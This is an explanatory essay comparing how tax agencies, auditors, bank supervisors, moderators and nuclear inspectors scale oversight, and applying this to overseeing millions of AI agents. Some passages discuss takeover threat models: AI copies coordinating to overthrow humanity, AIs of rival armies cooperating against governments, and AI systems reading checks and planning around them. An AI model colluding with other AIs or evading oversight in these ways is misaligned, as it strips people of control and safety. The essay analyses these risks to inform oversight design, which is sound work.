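# How small oversight bodies govern far larger organizations, and what this implies for overseeing many AI systems

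## What does a small oversight body do, and why compare it with overseeing AI?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, examines roughly one individual income tax return in 300. People filed 161.2 million individual returns for tax year 2021, the latest year for which the time limit for audits has passed. By September 2025 the agency had finished or begun examining about 510,000 of them, or 0.32 percent, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). It accepts most returns as filed. At the end of that September it employed 8,609 revenue agents, who conduct audits, or about one for every 19,000 individual returns it had processed that year. Taxpayers nonetheless paid $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Audits closed that fiscal year led the agency to recommend a further $26.8 billion, about half a percent of that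 sum.

An oversight body is a group, such as an auditor, regulator, inspectorate or board, that checks the conduct of others and can correct or punish it. Its overseen population is all the people, firms or transactions it is responsible for, and is usually far larger than the body itself. Overseeing AI raises a similar problem because companies now run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, and one company may soon run millions of them. About 81,000 IRS employees collect taxes from a country of 342 million people. A modest number of people might likewise be able to keep a very large population of agents in order, unless the IRS succeeds for reasons that don't apply to AI.

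### The four parts of oversight

An oversight body needs to obtain information about what those it oversees have done, examine some of it, judge whether it meets a standard, and impose sanctions where it does not. This list adapts a definition of accountability from the study of public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The list separates examination from judgement because one can fail when the other does not. For example, an auditor may look at the right document and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

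The IRS has all four parts. Information comes from taxpayers and from third parties such as employers, who sent in 4.5 billion forms on wages and other payments in fiscal year 2025. Computers match these forms against tax returns, and the agency closed 987,460 cases found this way, about twice the number of audits. The examination part consists of the audits themselves, which numbered 497,621. The agency picks returns by several methods, including random sampling and computerized screening, and conducts four in five audits by mail. The remaining fifth, conducted face to face, accounted for $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion.

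Judgement is the examiner's finding on whether the taxpayer owes more. Of the closed audits of individual returns for 2021, 13 percent ended with no change. Sanctions range from extra tax, interest and penalties to prosecution, and the IRS completed 2,850 criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. Somebody has to build and pay for the power to punish. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who stressed that accountability involves "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". Enough violations at once would exhaust the capacity to punish them.

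### Oversight and management

A restaurant's managers, not the IRS, decide what it cooks and whom it hires. This difference between managing and overseeing matters for any comparison of headcounts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, places oversight outside the main chain of decisions. An overseer watches a process that would run without them and steps in to correct it, while a manager's choices help produce the result. By this definition, a person who must approve every output of an AI system, and approves them all without reading, is part of the process and is not overseeing it. A company's board is a mixed case because it is part of the company and makes some of its largest decisions, but stands outside the daily work and can dismiss the people who direct it.

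*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which a person studies how a system performs over many tasks and then retrains or redesigns it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who notices over some weeks that the reports are getting worse is doing systemic oversight. Correcting single outputs takes more labour as the volume grows, unless the radiologist lets more reports through unread. Studying aggregate data need not, which is one reason to think that small oversight bodies are possible.

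The IRS ratio of one revenue agent per 19,000 returns, however, leaves out the payroll clerks who report wages and the paid preparers who electronically filed 86.7 million of the year's 162.8 million individual returns. A firm with thousands of employees likewise has supervisors and bookkeepers who keep much of it in order before any inspector arrives. An outside oversight body can be small partly because internal management is so extensive. Anyone who proposes a similarly small body for AI agents has to say who, or what, will do that internal work.

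### Coverage, detection and the scaling exponent

Coverage is the share of the overseen population, or of its work, that an oversight body examines in a given period. Coverage can vary widely around the average. For tax year 2021, the IRS examined 0.2 percent of individual returns with incomes between $50,000 and $500,000, 6.6 percent of those with incomes of $10 million or more, and 35.9 percent of returns from corporations with at least $20 billion in assets.

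Detection probability is the chance that the body finds a given violation:

detection probability = coverage × chance that an examination recognises the violation

If auditors examine 0.3 percent of some class of returns, and an audit uncovers a certain trick half the time, anyone in that class who uses the trick has a 0.15 percent chance of being caught each year. The formula has to use the coverage of similar cases, which may be much higher than the average if the body chooses its subjects well. Coverage also has to include automated checks. Computer matching is likely to catch a salary that an employer reported and the taxpayer left out, even if no person opens the file, but it will not catch cash that nobody reported.

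What happens when the population grows? A common way to describe it is a power law, in which effort equals a constant times N^b, where N is the size of the population and b is the scaling exponent. When the population grows k times, effort grows k^b times. An exponent of 1 means that effort grows in proportion, an exponent between 0 and 1 that it grows more slowly, and an exponent of 0 that it does not grow. Take a body of 100 that oversees 10,000 people and covers 5 percent of them each year:

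| Scaling exponent | Overseers for 10,000 people | Overseers for 100,000 | Overseers for 10 million | Coverage at 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | about 316 | about 3,162 | about 1.6% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5% |

If each overseer keeps handling the same number of cases a year, as the last column supposes, coverage changes by a factor of k^(b−1). Coverage then gets thinner whenever the exponent b is below 1, unless each examination takes less work. This calculation doesn't show whether thinner coverage is good enough.

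For the same reason, the exponents that researchers have measured from budgets and payrolls for several kinds of organization need careful reading. They reflect what people spent, which may be less than the task required. For example, IRS staff fell by 19 percent in the year to September 2025, mainly because employees took resignation and early-retirement offers. The agency started 30 percent fewer audits of individual returns in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. These declines are not evidence that the country had become easier to tax.

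"Size" is ambiguous too. It can mean people, transactions, money or possible harm, and a body may keep pace with one of these while falling behind another. Between 1996 and 2025, the IRS's staff shrank from 106,642 full-time equivalents to 95,226, while the population of the United States grew by about 27 percent and the tax the agency collected more than tripled (before adjusting for inflation). Its staff therefore fell relative to the population, and fell much further relative to the tax collected. The larger drop could mean that the agency fell far behind or that it became far more productive, and these figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

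The number of taxpayers is also a poor guide to where the money is. Corporate returns made up 1.5 percent of the audits the IRS closed in fiscal year 2025 but about 45 percent of the additional tax it recommended, as the law firm Morgan Lewis calculated in *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026). Only 512 corporations with $20 billion or more in assets filed returns for 2021. An agency could watch all of them closely, and so keep watch over most of the money, with hardly any change in staff as millions of small businesses opened. This works because each small business can cost the treasury only a limited amount. It is less clear that an AI agent with a minor task can do only limited harm, because it may hold the password to an important system. The number of agents is also an unreliable measure, since a company can start or stop a thousand copies in an afternoon.

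### The argument from the number of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could overpower humanity by their numbers, even if none of them were cleverer than a capable person. His argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that in about 2036 developers train the first system able to do a remote worker's job, that the training takes 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The amount of computing used in training would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount again to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

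That would be over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) concludes that OpenAI already had the computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow range of tasks. One calculation in the article, which compares the text that AI systems process in a day with what a human worker reads, thinks and writes, gives 7 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,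 expects millions of instances that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. At that speed, a million copies would do as much thinking in an hour as 50 million people, so counting only the copies would badly understate the work to be overseen.

Small oversight bodies already govern populations that vastly outnumber them, so being outnumbered cannot by itself mean losing control. But in his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumes at the outset that the AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and considers what would follow. Under that assumption the tax agency is not a reassuring example, because if all American taxpayers agreed to stop paying, its 8,609 revenue agents could do very little. Even in an ordinary year the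 agency depends on people cooperating. In fiscal year 2025 only 2.5 percent of audits ended with the taxpayer rejecting the examiner's finding, but those 12,192 cases involved $12.6 billion, nearly half of all the extra tax recommended.

The precedent addresses a narrower claim, that there will be too many copies for people to check, whatever the copies are trying to do. A summary of a later interview with Karnofsky in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) describes a similar worry, that an AI "population explosion" could outpace human decision-making. The record of small oversight bodies is relevant evidence against that claim but does not yet refute it.

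### What the reply has to establish

The existence of small oversight bodies proves little, because a small body can be bad at its job. Supporting the reply requires cases in which the overseen population grew, oversight effort grew more slowly, and serious violations stayed under control. The population must also have grown in the sense that matters for AI, which is probably how much harm it could do, and only incidentally how many agents it contains.

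The comparison also requires that what makes small oversight bodies succeed carries over to AI. Taxpayers know they can be fined and jailed, but economists and AI researchers disagree about how far theories of principals and agents (those who delegate work and those who do it) fit a machine. Taxpayers also make decisions more or less independently, whereas copies of one AI model share whatever flaws their training left in them, so many may go wrong together (correlated failure). In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that even the AI systems of rival armies might cooperate against both governments, because their makers are likely to train them in broadly similar ways. Similarity between copies can also help an overseer, since what an examiner learns from one may hold for the rest. But it means the overseer can't assume that most copies are behaving well at any given moment.

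Time is a harder problem. The IRS can open a 2021 return two years late, find the error and collect the money with interest. Its low coverage is tolerable because most of what it misses is money, and a treasury can survive losing some. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which reviews oversight mechanisms that AI laboratories might borrow, finds that people built them all for slower activities inside one country, and for risks that they could describe in advance and mostly undo. It adds that an AI system may be able to read the check and plan around it. Where a single missed violation could do irreparable damage, even a 90 percent chance of detection may be too low. Answering this problem requires showing either that such cases are few enough to examine one by one or that some barrier prevents them without an examiner.

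AI could also do some of the examining. Cotra expects that auditors may need AI to keep up if AI makes fraud faster, subtler and more frequent. An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the actions or outputs of other AI systems and flags some for people to examine. Monitors could greatly increase coverage while taking little human time. But they would need overseeing too, so the case for using them has to account for the people needed to check them.

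## How does oversight effort grow with the size of what is overseen?

Financial auditors provide some of the best evidence on this question because they record the hours they spend on each client. *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations* (Bell, Knechel and Willingham, 1994) compared audit hours with the client's total assets in 249 audits that one large international accounting firm carried out between 1986 and 1989. The comparison included only domestic work and domestic assets.

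Audit hours rose with client assets, but much more slowly. Clients in the smallest tenth had $1.3 million in assets on average and took 257 hours each. Those in the largest tenth had about $1 billion and took 5,700 hours, which is 764 times the assets but only 22 times the hours. Audit time per $1,000 of assets fell from 0.193 hours to 0.006.

Bell and colleagues fitted a power law to all 249 audits and got a scaling exponent of 0.44, which means audit hours grow roughly with the square root of the client's assets. At that rate, a client with twice the assets takes about 36 percent more hours, and one with 100 times the assets takes fewer than eight times as many.

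Several things probably explain why audit hours grow more slowly than client size. Every audit includes some work that hardly depends on the client's size. Auditors also test samples of transactions, and a sample need not grow with the accounts it comes from. Large clients also do more of their own checking. Bell and colleagues reported that clients' internal audit departments were expanding, and that large, sophisticated clients were becoming less willing to pay outside auditors to test routine transactions. Some of the apparent saving may therefore be work that moved to the client's own staff, which a count of outside auditors' hours leaves out.

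The exponent is also less reliable for very large clients. The power law explains 76 percent of the variation in the logarithm of hours but only 55 percent of the variation in hours. A single straight line explains 82 percent of that variation, and a pair of straight lines explains 83 percent. In the two-line model, an audit of a client with under $25 million in assets takes about 264 hours plus 24 hours for each $1 million in assets, while each extra $1 million at a larger client adds only 4.4 hours.

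The power law and the straight line diverge when extrapolated to larger clients. On a straight line, the savings from size come from the fixed starting hours, and they fade as those hours become a small part of the total. The average client in the top tenth took 5,700 hours. For a client ten times as large, the power law gives about 15,700 hours and the straight line about 46,000. The sample is too small at the top to show which is right, because only 35 clients had more than $100 million in assets and the largest had $4.2 billion. Those few large clients also dominate any measure of fit in raw hours, which favours the straight line. Applying the 0.44 exponent to something thousands of times larger means relying on the part of the curve with the least data.

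More recent fee figures show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking External Audit Fees to Lower Audit Costs* (Palmer, Brucker and Olveda, 2019) reports what 957 of the 1,000 largest US companies by revenue paid their auditors in 2016. The median audit fee per $1 million of revenue was $313 for the 100 largest companies, $664 for the next 400 and $1,053 for those ranked 501 to 1,000.

In retail and wholesale trade, Palmer and colleagues estimated that the ratio of fees to revenue falls as revenue to the power −0.578. Total fees, which are that ratio times revenue, therefore grow as revenue to the power 0.422. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue would pay about $3.4 million, and one with $20 billion about $4.6 million. These totals include tax advice and other services as well as the audit.

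Encouragingly, two data sets three decades apart both produce exponents a little above 0.4, although one uses hours and assets and the other uses fees and revenue. Fees are an imperfect measure of effort because hourly rates vary. In the 1980s sample, the average fee per hour was $60 for the smallest clients and $73 for the largest, so fees grew somewhat faster than hours. Audit fees also vary by industry. The median was about 0.10 percent of revenue in the information industry and in finance, but only 0.04 percent in retail and wholesale trade.

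### One large client or many small ones

The exponent of 0.44 describes how audit hours grow as a single client gets bigger, not as an audit firm takes on more clients. In the sample of 249, a client with $1 billion in assets took 5,700 hours to audit. It would take 764 of the smallest clients to hold the same assets, and at 257 hours each they would need about 196,000 hours, or 34 times as many. If a population grows by adding members of the same size, and each needs its own examination, total hours grow in proportion to the number of members, which is an exponent of 1, no matter how few hours a very large client needs for its size.

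Overseeing each member can take less effort when the members are similar. In *Evidence of Industry Scale Effects on Audit Hours, Billing Rates, and Pricing*, Dekeyser, Gaeremynck and Willekens studied all 895 audits of private companies that one large accounting firm performed in Belgium in 2000. Where an office had more clients in an industry, its auditors spent fewer hours on each, after allowing for other differences between the clients. Dekeyser and colleagues attribute this to learning, since what auditors find out about one brewery, for example, helps them audit the next. To test whether quality fell, they checked whether the clients' managers made more use of accounting adjustments to manipulate reported profits, and found no sign of it.

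That is a narrow test of quality, and offices with many clients in an industry may differ from others in ways the data don't record. Still, the result suggests how effort might grow more slowly than the number of things overseen. Overseeing copies of one AI model could save more effort, but only on what the copies share, and their instructions, permissions and files may differ.

### Bank supervision

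The hours that supervisors spend on a bank depend on how much work the bank takes to supervise and how much they care whether it fails. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, tried to separate these influences. They used records of the hours that staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, spent between 1998 and 2014 on about 770 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $1 billion in assets.

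In their model, the hours needed at a bank with assets A are:

hours = e^s × A^α

Here s is the intensity of supervision, and a higher s lowers the bank's chance of distress the following year. The exponent α is how fast supervisory hours must grow with assets to keep that chance the same. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate α at 0.60 when distress means failure, so a bank that is 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more hours to have the same chance of failure. The estimate is 0.52 when distress also includes a failing grade from supervisors, and 0.76 when it means a very low return on assets. Only the estimates of 0.52 and 0.60 are statistically significantly below 1.

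Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look useless or even harmful. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the companies in its district with its own staff, and the largest companies in a district get 86 percent more hours than companies of the same size and rating that aren't among the largest in theirs. They also used the examination calendar and the workload from other banks in the district. Combining all three, they estimate that doubling the hours at a bank lowers its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent.

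If equal protection were the only goal, supervisors' hours would rise with bank assets to the power of about 0.6. Hours actually rose almost in proportion to assets. Eisenbach and colleagues infer that supervisors put extra weight on large banks because their failure can damage the rest of the economy. In the estimates for outright failure, this weight grows with assets to the power 1.4. The exponent for actual hours is a weighted average of 0.6 and 1.4, which equals 1 if the two are weighted equally.

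One-for-one growth is at the top of the range of estimates, though. The exponent drops to about 0.8 when the calculation allows for a jump in attention at $10 billion in assets. An earlier analysis by the same economists, Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), estimated that a bank twice the size receives 62 percent more hours, which implies an exponent of about 0.7.

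The financial crisis of 2007–09 made the concern with large banks much stronger. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by roughly half afterwards, but the extra hours did not reach everyone. Comparing banks of the same size and rating, Eisenbach and colleagues found that hours rose by about 90 percent at those with $10 billion or more in assets and fell by about 20 percent at smaller ones. (Liberty Street Economics had earlier put the changes at 65 percent up and 19 percent down.)

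According to the model, this shift lowered risk at large banks but raised it by more at small ones, so the average bank became more likely to get into distress. The shift may still have been justified, because one large failure can do more damage than many small ones. The net increase in risk is also much smaller when banks are weighted by size. Eisenbach and colleagues don't judge whether the shift was justified, because that depends on how much worse a large failure is.

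Economies of scale in oversight may never lead to a smaller staff. If a failure becomes more harmful as the overseen organization grows, a sensible overseer will want to make failure less likely, and the extra protection can use up all the effort saved. An AI system that controls more money or machinery might likewise need less oversight per transaction but more in total.

### Why interaction raises the exponent and compartments lower it

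Auditors and bank supervisors mostly examine organizations one at a time. Some oversight instead deals with interactions among members of a population, and the number of possible problems can then grow faster than the population. *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) offers a simple model of this. It defines a "regulator" as anything whose main job is to moderate or coordinate others, such as managers in companies, lawyers in cities and the genes in a cell that control other genes.

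Suppose an organization has f workers and any two of them may clash with probability μ. There are f(f−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of clashes is μf(f−1)/2. If each regulator can handle θ clashes, the organization needs this many regulators:

r = μf(f−1) / 2θ

For a large number of workers f, the number of regulators needed grows as f². If each pair of workers has a 0.2 probability of clashing and each regulator can handle ten clashes, 20 workers need about 4 regulators, but 200 workers need about 400. If a regulator costs half as much as a worker produces, the 400 regulators use up everything the 200 workers make. An organization in which everyone can interact with everyone else therefore has a maximum size.

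Dividing the workers into departments removes this limit. If each department has a fixed size and its members cannot clash with outsiders, each contains a fixed number of possible clashes and needs a fixed number of regulators. Doubling the workforce then doubles the number of departments and regulators, so the number of regulators grows with an exponent of 1. Many real systems should fall between 1 and 2, because some clashes occur between departments.

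The biological evidence fits reasonably well. Bacterial genes act in a shared space with few internal walls, and the number of regulatory genes grows with an exponent of 1.65 in small bacteria and 1.37 in large bacteria, which have some informal compartments. The exponent is close to 1 in single-celled organisms with real internal compartments.

Yang and colleagues found that the number of managers in human organizations grew with the number of employees to the power 0.94 across 121 US federal agencies, 0.91 across 802 Norwegian companies, 0.85 across 1,344 US universities and colleges, and 0.72 across 2,759 South Korean companies. An organization with ten times as many employees would have 8.7 times as many managers at the highest of these exponents and 5.2 times as many at the lowest. Wikipedia has no departments, but its editors cluster around topics, and the number of administrators grew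 with the number of contributors to the power 0.78. Cities mix people more freely, and across 422 US metropolitan areas the number of lawyers grew with the working population to the power 1.28, so a city ten times as large would have 19 times as many lawyers.

This ordering supports the model, but not strongly. Yang and colleagues judged how compartmentalized each system was from descriptions rather than measuring it. The basic model also cannot produce exponents below 1, which nearly all the human organizations have. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger organizations find economies that the model leaves out. The data are snapshots of organizations of different sizes and don't track any one organization as it grows. Yang and colleagues note that many kinds of organization, including universities, have built up more administration over time, which a snapshot can't explain.

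The number of managers depends on the mix of occupations as well as on size and structure. Among industries and among federal agencies, those with a wider mix tended to have more managers than their size predicted. The correlation was fairly strong for industries (0.59) and weak for agencies (0.20). People doing many different jobs seem to need more coordination than the same number of people doing one job.

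Managers and lawyers are imperfect stand-ins for outside overseers. Managers direct the work as well as checking it. Lawyers draw up contracts and argue for clients, and most have no authority over anyone. A city may have more lawyers per person because it has more company headquarters. So the exponents are better evidence about the effort of coordination than about the effort of catching violations.

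The reasoning behind the model may still matter for AI agents. A million agents that can all message each other form about 500 billion pairs. Nobody would check every pair, but a problem could start in any of them. Restricting which agents can exchange messages or edit the same files would work like dividing a company into departments. It would keep oversight effort closer to proportional to the number of agents, as long as they could not get around the restrictions.

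### Moderation on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion website with more than a million communities, where volunteer moderators remove comments that break the rules. Moderating Reddit is closer to overseeing a population than managing a company is, because anyone can join and the moderators don't direct what people do. In *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024) measured how several kinds of activity grow with the number of active users. Their main estimates come from 2,828 communities, which they sorted by topic.

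Comment removals grew in proportion to the number of users raised to the power of 1.18. A community with ten times as many users therefore had about 15 times as many removals, or about 50% more per user. Across all 107,006 communities in the data, the exponent was 1.16. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that growth increases the burden of enforcement, with no economies of scale.

Much of this burden comes from people writing more. Comments grew with an exponent of 1.12, so when the number of users rises tenfold, removals per comment rise by only about 15 percent. Enforcement is roughly proportional to the number of comments. As with the IRS, how fast oversight effort grows relative to size depends on how size is measured.

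The figures count removals, so they don't show how many moderators a community had, how long they worked, or how many violations they missed. Moderators with better tools may remove many more comments in an hour, and some removals may not have involved a person, since moderators can set up automated programs (bots) to delete comments.

Comments posted by bots, such as reminders of the rules, grew with an exponent of 0.95, with a margin of error that includes 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues read this as a sign that automation keeps pace with growth but doesn't yet relieve the human moderators. It is hard to tell from the number of bot comments whether moderators' work has eased, because a bot that posts ten times as many reminders doesn't need ten times as much human labour. A fall in the work left for people would show relief, and the steep growth in removals at least gives no sign of one.

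The amount of moderation also varied a great deal among communities of the same size. Those that discussed news, politics or history needed more removals and bot comments than expected for their size, while gardening communities needed much less moderation of every kind.

The table lists these exponents. They describe different activities, and only the range for equal protection shows how effort grows when the result of oversight stays the same.

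| What grows | Measure of size | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit hours | Client's assets | 0.44 | Bell and colleagues |
| Accounting firms' fees, retail and wholesale | Client's revenue | 0.42 | Palmer and colleagues |
| Supervisors' hours needed for equal protection | Bank's assets | 0.52–0.76 | Eisenbach and colleagues |
| Supervisors' hours actually worked | Bank's assets | About 0.8–1 | Eisenbach and colleagues |
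| Managers | Employees | 0.72–0.94 | Yang and colleagues |
| Wikipedia administrators | Contributors | 0.78 | Yang and colleagues |
| Lawyers | City's working population | 1.28 | Yang and colleagues |
| Comments removed on Reddit | Active users | 1.18 | Bhattacharya and colleagues |

### The arithmetic of hierarchy

Almost any large organization has a handful of people at the top, which can make it seem that a few people oversee everyone. Simple arithmetic shows why this is misleading. Suppose N workers each have a supervisor, each supervisor has s subordinates, and the supervisors have supervisors of their own until one person remains. The number of supervisors is:

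N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + … + 1 = (N−1)/(s−1)

If each overseer supervises s others, a bottom layer of N needs about N/(s−1) overseers in total when N is large. The number of layers is log N / log s, because each layer is s times smaller than the one below it.

If each supervisor has ten subordinates, a million workers need 100,000 supervisors in the first layer, 10,000 in the second, and so on up to one at the top. That makes 111,111 supervisors in six layers. Ten million workers need 1,111,111 supervisors in seven layers. A tenfold increase in workers therefore adds only one layer, and there is still one person at the top. But the number of supervisors also grows about tenfold, remaining at about 11 percent of the number of workers.

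The same hierarchy therefore has an exponent of 0 if one counts only the top and 1 if one counts everyone who supervises. The layers in between are expensive. Managers together receive 15 percent of all employees' pay in the United States, according to Yang and colleagues.

When the number of managers grows more slowly than the workforce, each manager has to supervise more people. If the number of managers grows with an exponent of 0.72, as in the South Korean companies, the number of employees per manager grows with an exponent of 0.28 and nearly doubles when the company becomes ten times as large. With an exponent of 0.94, as in the federal agencies, the number of employees per manager rises by only 15 percent. A manager with twice as many subordinates must give each of them less attention, unless their work has become more uniform or something else does part of the checking.

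Audit teams adapt in a similar way. At the smallest clients in the sample from the 1980s, partners and managers did 25 percent of the work, mid-level auditors called seniors did 43 percent and junior staff did 32 percent. At the largest clients, the shares were 17, 28 and 55 percent. Bell and colleagues explain that seniors on a small audit mostly test records themselves, because the job is too small to justify another layer. As audits grow, seniors spend more time supervising juniors. Large audits stay affordable partly because lower-paid staff do more of the checking.

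Extra layers also lose information, which a headcount doesn't show. For example, if each layer recognizes and passes up 90 percent of the serious problems that reach it, only about 53 percent get through six layers. An organization can bypass the layers by letting workers report directly to the top, but the few people there can then read only a small part of what arrives. A small group overseeing a very large population of AI agents would face the same choice, and what it knew would depend largely on the people or automated systems in the layers below.

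### Staffing ratios

Ratios of overseers to overseen vary widely. In the table below, the tax figures are for 2025 and the others are older. The bank and audit ratios are based on recorded hours, converted to full-time staff at 1,900 hours a year, the figure Eisenbach and colleagues use.

| Overseers | Period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| IRS revenue agents | 2025 | 1 for every 19,000 individual tax returns |
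| All IRS employees | 2025 | 1 for every 4,200 US residents |
| Federal Reserve supervisors | 1998–2014 | 3 for every 4 bank holding companies |
| Auditors, largest tenth of clients | 1986–89 | 3 for each company |
| Auditors, smallest tenth of clients | 1986–89 | 1 for every 7 companies |

Much of this variation comes from the choice of unit. A tax return may represent one person's wages, while a bank holding company may have thousands of employees and millions of customers. The ratios also leave out people elsewhere who do some of the same work. The Federal Reserve, for example, shares bank supervision with other agencies.

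The main limit of these ratios is that they show only what people chose to spend. To find out how much oversight is enough, researchers need to study what happens when the number of overseers changes, and bank supervision is one of the few fields where they have tried. By Eisenbach and colleagues' measure, the scarcity of Federal Reserve supervisors rose by more than 50 percent between 2006 and 2009, because banks became riskier and new ones came under supervision faster than the staff could grow. They estimate that bank distress during the crisis and its aftermath would have been about 10 percent lower if the 2014 staffing had been in place from 2007.

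They also roughly calculated whether more supervision would pay for itself. Adding 1 percent to the Federal Reserve's supervision budget in 2017 would have cost $16 million, or $47 million if two other federal bank regulators had expanded by the same proportion. The expected saving from fewer bank failures was about $270 million. They left out what banks spend on dealing with supervisors, and they assumed that an extra hour of supervision would have the same effect as the average past hour. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the United States had too few bank supervisors, even after their number had grown over nearly a decade.

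## What can a sample reveal about work nobody has checked?

An overseer can use sampling theory, but not records of hours and fees, to work out how much checking a given purpose requires. Estimating how common a fault is takes far less checking than finding its only instance.

### Estimating a rate

Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 expense claims at random from a company's files and finds errors in 50 of them, or 5 percent. The rate in all the files is probably close to that. For 95 percent confidence, the margin of error is about:

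1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) × √((N−n)/(N−1))

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of claims in the sample, and N is the number of claims on file. N appears only in the last factor, which is close to 1 unless the sample includes a large share of the claims on file. The margin is 1.28 percentage points either way with 10,000 claims on file and 1.35 points with 10 million, so the examiner loses almost no precision when the files are a thousand times larger.

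A claim picked at random has the same chance of being wrong whether it comes from ten thousand claims or ten million, as long as the error rate is the same. This also gives the chance of coming across at least one bad item. If a share p of the items are bad, a single draw turns up a good one with probability 1−p, and n draws turn up nothing but good ones with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad item is therefore:

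1 − (1−p)^n

If 1 percent of items are bad, a random sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. This formula assumes an infinite population, but correcting for the real size changes little. The chance is 95.3 percent with 10,000 items and 95.0 percent with 10 million. The effort of checking therefore barely grows with the population, and its scaling exponent is almost 0.

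Rarer faults take larger samples to detect. To be 95 percent confident of finding at least one case of a fault that affects a fraction p of items, a reviewer has to check about 3/p items. That is about 3,000 checks for a fault in one item per thousand, and about 3 million for a fault in one per million.

An inspector who checks 299 items and finds nothing wrong can say with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is below 1 percent. A population of 10 million could still contain almost 100,000 faulty items. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) warns in its plant inspection guidance that sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent". It gives 99 percent as a common confidence level for plants that will be planted, and 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. Inspectors need a sample of 161 to detect a 1 percent infestation with 80 percent confidence,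 and 459 to detect it with 99 percent confidence. The extra work is presumably worth it because a pest on a living plant can spread.

### Finding a single item

Now suppose exactly one item is bad, and it is enough to cause a disaster. For example, a company's AI agents might take 10 million actions, one of which gives an attacker control of a power station. Every item is equally likely to be in the sample, so the chance of finding the bad one is n/N, the fraction examined. A sample of 299 has a 3 percent chance of including it among 10,000 items and a 0.003 percent chance among 10 million. A 95 percent chance takes 9,500 checks in the first case and 9.5 million in the second, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of items, an exponent of 1.

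The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has nearly this problem in safeguards, its work of verifying that states do not divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Its inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make a bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kilograms from containers holding 0.8 kilograms each would have to empty ten of them and claim that they were still full. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the agency plans its samples around the chance of finding at least one defective item, such as an emptied container, when enough items are defective to yield a significant quantity.

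If inspectors check n of N containers at random, any one falsified container escapes with probability 1−n/N. All d falsified containers escape with a probability of about (1−n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing a diversion that the agency is willing to tolerate, and solving for n gives the agency's rule:

n ≈ N(1−β^(1/d))

The rule is approximate because each container the inspectors clear slightly raises the chance that the next is a false one. With d = 10 and β = 5 percent, inspectors have to check 25.9 percent of the containers however many there are, or about 259 out of 1,000 and 2,590 out of 10,000.

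The table gives the number of checks, rounded, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad item.

| Items in the population | If 1 percent are bad | If 10 are bad | If 1 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 | 260 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 295 | 2,590 | 9,500 |
| 10 million | 300 | 2.59 million | 9.5 million |

The columns differ because overseers can tolerate different numbers of faults. Factories can often accept a certain percentage of defective parts. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a customer and a supplier can agree on the largest share of defective parts a delivery may contain, so a larger delivery may contain more of them. The tolerable loss of plutonium doesn't grow with the stockpile, because a bomb takes the same 8 kilograms however large the stockpile is.

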